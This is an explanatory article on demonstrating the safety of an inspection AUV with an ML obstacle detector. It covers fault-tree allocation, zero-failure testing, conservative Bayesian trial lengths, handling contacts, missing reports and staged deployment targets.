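The robot could hit the structure because its ML detector fails to recognise it, or for another reason, such as a jammed thruster or a sudden current. In a fault tree, an OR gate joins these two causes. The owner gives each half the target, 0.001 contacts per dive.

Suppose the AUV approaches 20 objects per dive, and a sonar backup fails to stop it 1 time in 50 after the detector has missed an object. An AND gate joins the two failures. If q is the chance that the detector misses an object, then

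20 × q × 1/50 ≤ 0.001

so q can be at most 0.0025, or 1 object in 400. By the zero-event rule, the detector has to recognise 1,197 objects in a row to demonstrate this. The AUV would meet that many in only 60 dives, so testing components separately can save a great deal of time at sea.

However, the calculation depends on the sonar figure. Showing that the backup fails less than 1 time in 50 takes 149 tests without a failure, all in conditions where the detector fails. If stirred-up silt affects both sensors, the backup might fail 1 time in 10 when the detector has missed something. This cause alone would then produce an expected 0.005 contacts per dive, more than twice the whole target.

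The other half of the target, fewer than 0.001 contacts per dive from thrusters, currents and everything else, also needs evidence. Showing this at sea would take almost 3,000 dives without such a contact, so the owner would rely on component tests for much of the evidence and use the record of whole dives to check whether the fault tree had left something out.

The equal split is only a first attempt. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try different allocations and see which is most practical. With a better backup that fails 1 time in 200, for example, the detector could miss 1 object in 100. They also expect engineers to retrain the detector if it can't meet its share.

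### Why video frames are the wrong unit

Successive video frames are often not independent, but how closely their errors are linked depends on the cause. *The missing link* (2021), which describes a safety case for the perception software of automated cars, gives two examples. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent between frames while the weather stays the same. But an error caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car will recur in every frame.

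Consecutive errors matter more than scattered ones. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10 percent of frames independently, the chance of missing any given 14 frames in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. If it missed one stopped car in ten throughout the approach, its error rate per frame would still be 10 percent, but one approach in ten would end in a crash.

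Driving tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support the same conclusion. When a car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75 percent. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more.

The owner should therefore count one error for each object the detector fails to recognise in time for the AUV to keep its distance. Counting frames instead would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. At 100 frames per object, 1,197 correct frames could come from 12 objects. Twelve successes support a miss rate below 22 percent, rather than the 0.25 percent that 1,197 independent successes would support.

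Objects aren't always independent either. Twenty anodes photographed on one murky dive share the same water, so the owner should also check whether errors cluster by dive.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the trial?

The zero-event rule leaves out everything engineers learned before the first dive. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires the assessor to say how likely each possible contact rate is. Few people could justify such a detailed opinion, and the result depends heavily on it when the record contains no failures.

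Conservative Bayesian inference needs less prior information. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start with an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required rate p, and the assessor's confidence θ that the system already meets that goal. They also set a lower limit on the rate, since no vehicle is perfect. Many sets of beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

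For a record without failures, the least favourable case is that a good system only just meets its goal and a bad one only just misses the required rate. A bad system like that is the hardest to expose by testing. The confidence after n event-free dives is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the AUV's engineers aimed for 0.0002 contacts per dive, a tenth of the target rate, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that they succeeded. A robot that just meets the engineers' goal has a 92 percent chance of making 415 dives without a contact, while one at the target rate has a 44 percent chance. Weighting these chances by the assessor's confidence gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 for the first robot and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the second. The first makes up 95 percent of the total, so 415 dives without a contact are enough.

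| Confidence before the trial that the AUV meets its goal | Contact-free dives needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 415 |
| 80% | 865 |
| 50% | about 1,630 |
| 10% | about 2,850 |

Earlier evidence can therefore lengthen the trial as well as shorten it. In this example, it reduces the number of dives needed only if the assessor starts with more than about 56 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. RAND's method required 275 million miles without a death, while theirs required 69 million with 90 percent initial confidence and 476 million with 10 percent.

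The 95 percent figure also means something different in each method. In the zero-event rule, it means a robot at or above the target rate would pass at most 5 percent of the time. In the Bayesian calculation, it is the probability that this robot meets the target, given the evidence and the assessor's initial confidence.

That initial confidence needs support from outside the trial. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, checks on a simple safety subsystem, and the share of similar systems that proved as good as their developers had concluded. For a new inspection AUV, 90 percent confidence would be hard to defend, because the experts who assessed the REMUS faults often disagreed by a factor of a hundred and few similar robots have a published contact record. An owner who can't justify more than 50 percent might as well use the zero-event rule.

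The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many dives go well. Like the zero-event rule, it assumes that dives are independent and that the contact rate stays the same.

### What to do after a contact

A single contact greatly weakens the conservative argument. If the assessor takes 1 contact in 100,000 dives as the best rate any AUV could achieve, one contact raises the number of dives required from 415 to about 3,040. This is because the assessor now has to allow for the possibility that all the good robots are extremely good, which would make a contact strong evidence that this robot isn't a good one.

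The manufacturer may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero, but this may not be the cautious choice, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Following earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, they keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one of their examples, software needs 4,602 successful runs if it never fails but 9,229 runs in total if it fails once.

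For the owner's AUV, which option is stricter depends on when the contact happens. After a contact on dive 200, the robot could pass on dive 1,697 if the count restarted, but would need 2,371 dives in total if the contact stayed in the record. After a contact on dive 1,400, restarting the count would take longer. The owner can require whichever option takes longer.

Unlimited restarts would make the test meaningless. A robot that hits the structure at exactly the target rate has a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt, so it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Extending the trial after a contact also raises the chance of passing, but by less. If the owner accepts either no contacts in 1,497 dives or one contact in 2,371, the same robot has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. The owner should write down the rules for stopping and extending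 the trial before it begins.

### Different waters and new software

Suppose the AUV completes 1,500 dives without a contact, but only 150 of them in strong currents. Those 150 dives support only the claim that the contact rate in strong currents is below 2 percent, a limit ten times the target.

The human baseline can mix easy and hard conditions too. If three of the four ROV contacts happened on 200 dives in strong currents, the crews' rates were 1.5 percent there and 0.06 percent elsewhere. A single target of 0.2 percent would be stricter than the crews' rate in strong currents and looser than their rate elsewhere. The owner could set a target for each condition, but both targets would be very uncertain with so few contacts.

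Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a new version of the software or a new place. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new contact rate is no higher than the old one. If the old version has just passed with 415 dives, the new version needs the following.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further contact-free dives needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 120 |
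| 90% | about 725 |
| 80% | about 1,090 |

If the assessor is 80 percent confident that the update did no harm, the new version needs more dives than the old one did, because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old version met its goal and has no such direct evidence for the new one. The ten AUVs make about 125 dives a month, so monthly updates would leave just enough time to test each version, and only if the assessor were 99 percent confident that the update did no harm. Running the new detector on stored images could help justify that confidence, unless it misses objects that the old one found.

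### Missing reports

A pilot usually notices when an ROV bumps into a structure, but an AUV may brush against one without recording anything. If the AUV logs only half its contacts, its logged rate must be below 0.001 to meet a target of 0.002. The zero-event rule then requires almost 3,000 dives without a logged contact instead of 1,500. Motion sensors and checks for scratches after each dive could show how many contacts are missing from the log. Missing ROV reports, by contrast, make the crews look better than they are and the target too strict.

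Publishing only good records is more dangerous. Suppose twenty companies each make 300 dives with robots that hit the structure at twice the target rate. About six will have no contacts, by luck. If only those six publish, a buyer will see 1,800 dives without a contact and conclude that the robots meet the target.

Even when a record is complete, more failure-free runs don't always justify more confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies assessors who aren't sure that successive runs are independent. Failure-free runs raise their conservative confidence at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall, because the tests may have been unusually easy or failures may have gone unnoticed. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. An owner with thousands of dives without a recorded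 contact should therefore check that the dives included difficult conditions and that the AUV would have detected a contact.

### Revising a provisional target

The owner can use the AUV for low-risk work before it has completed 1,500 dives, and allow riskier work as the upper limit on the contact rate falls.

| Contact-free dives | Upper limit on the contact rate | Work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Supervised dives at twice the normal distance |
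| 300 | 1% | Unsupervised dives at twice the normal distance |
| 600 | 0.5% | Normal distance from structures that a light contact won't damage |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Normal distance from all structures |

Dives at twice the normal distance are easier, so they can't count fully towards permission to go closer. To account for this, the owner could count close approaches as well and start a separate count of contacts at the normal distance.

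Suppose the AUV has made 1,600 dives at the normal distance without a contact when the owner finishes reading the other 6,000 ROV reports. Those reports contain eight contacts, bringing the total to 12 in 8,000 dives. The estimated human rate falls to 0.0015, with an interval from 0.0008 to 0.0026. The AUV met the old target, but the new one requires 1,996 dives without a contact, so it needs about 400 more. The owner could let it continue its present work while it makes them, since the robot has not become worse.

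If the AUV has a contact on the next dive instead, the upper limit on its contact rate rises to about 0.3 percent. It no longer meets even the old target, and the owner should return it to the previous level of work until it reaches 2,371 dives in total with no further contact.

The human rate may also change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. ROVs could gain automatic collision avoidance, and an AUV that was once safer than their crews might no longer be. Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulators gather evidence from pilot studies, review it on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly.

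At 1,500 dives a year, a yearly review would be enough for the owner, with an extra review after any contact. The owner should tighten the target if better records show that people do better than previously thought, but doesn't have to loosen it if people do worse, especially if the AUV already meets it. A manufacturer whose robot has just failed will have good reason to ask for a looser target, so the owner should decide in advance what evidence would justify one.
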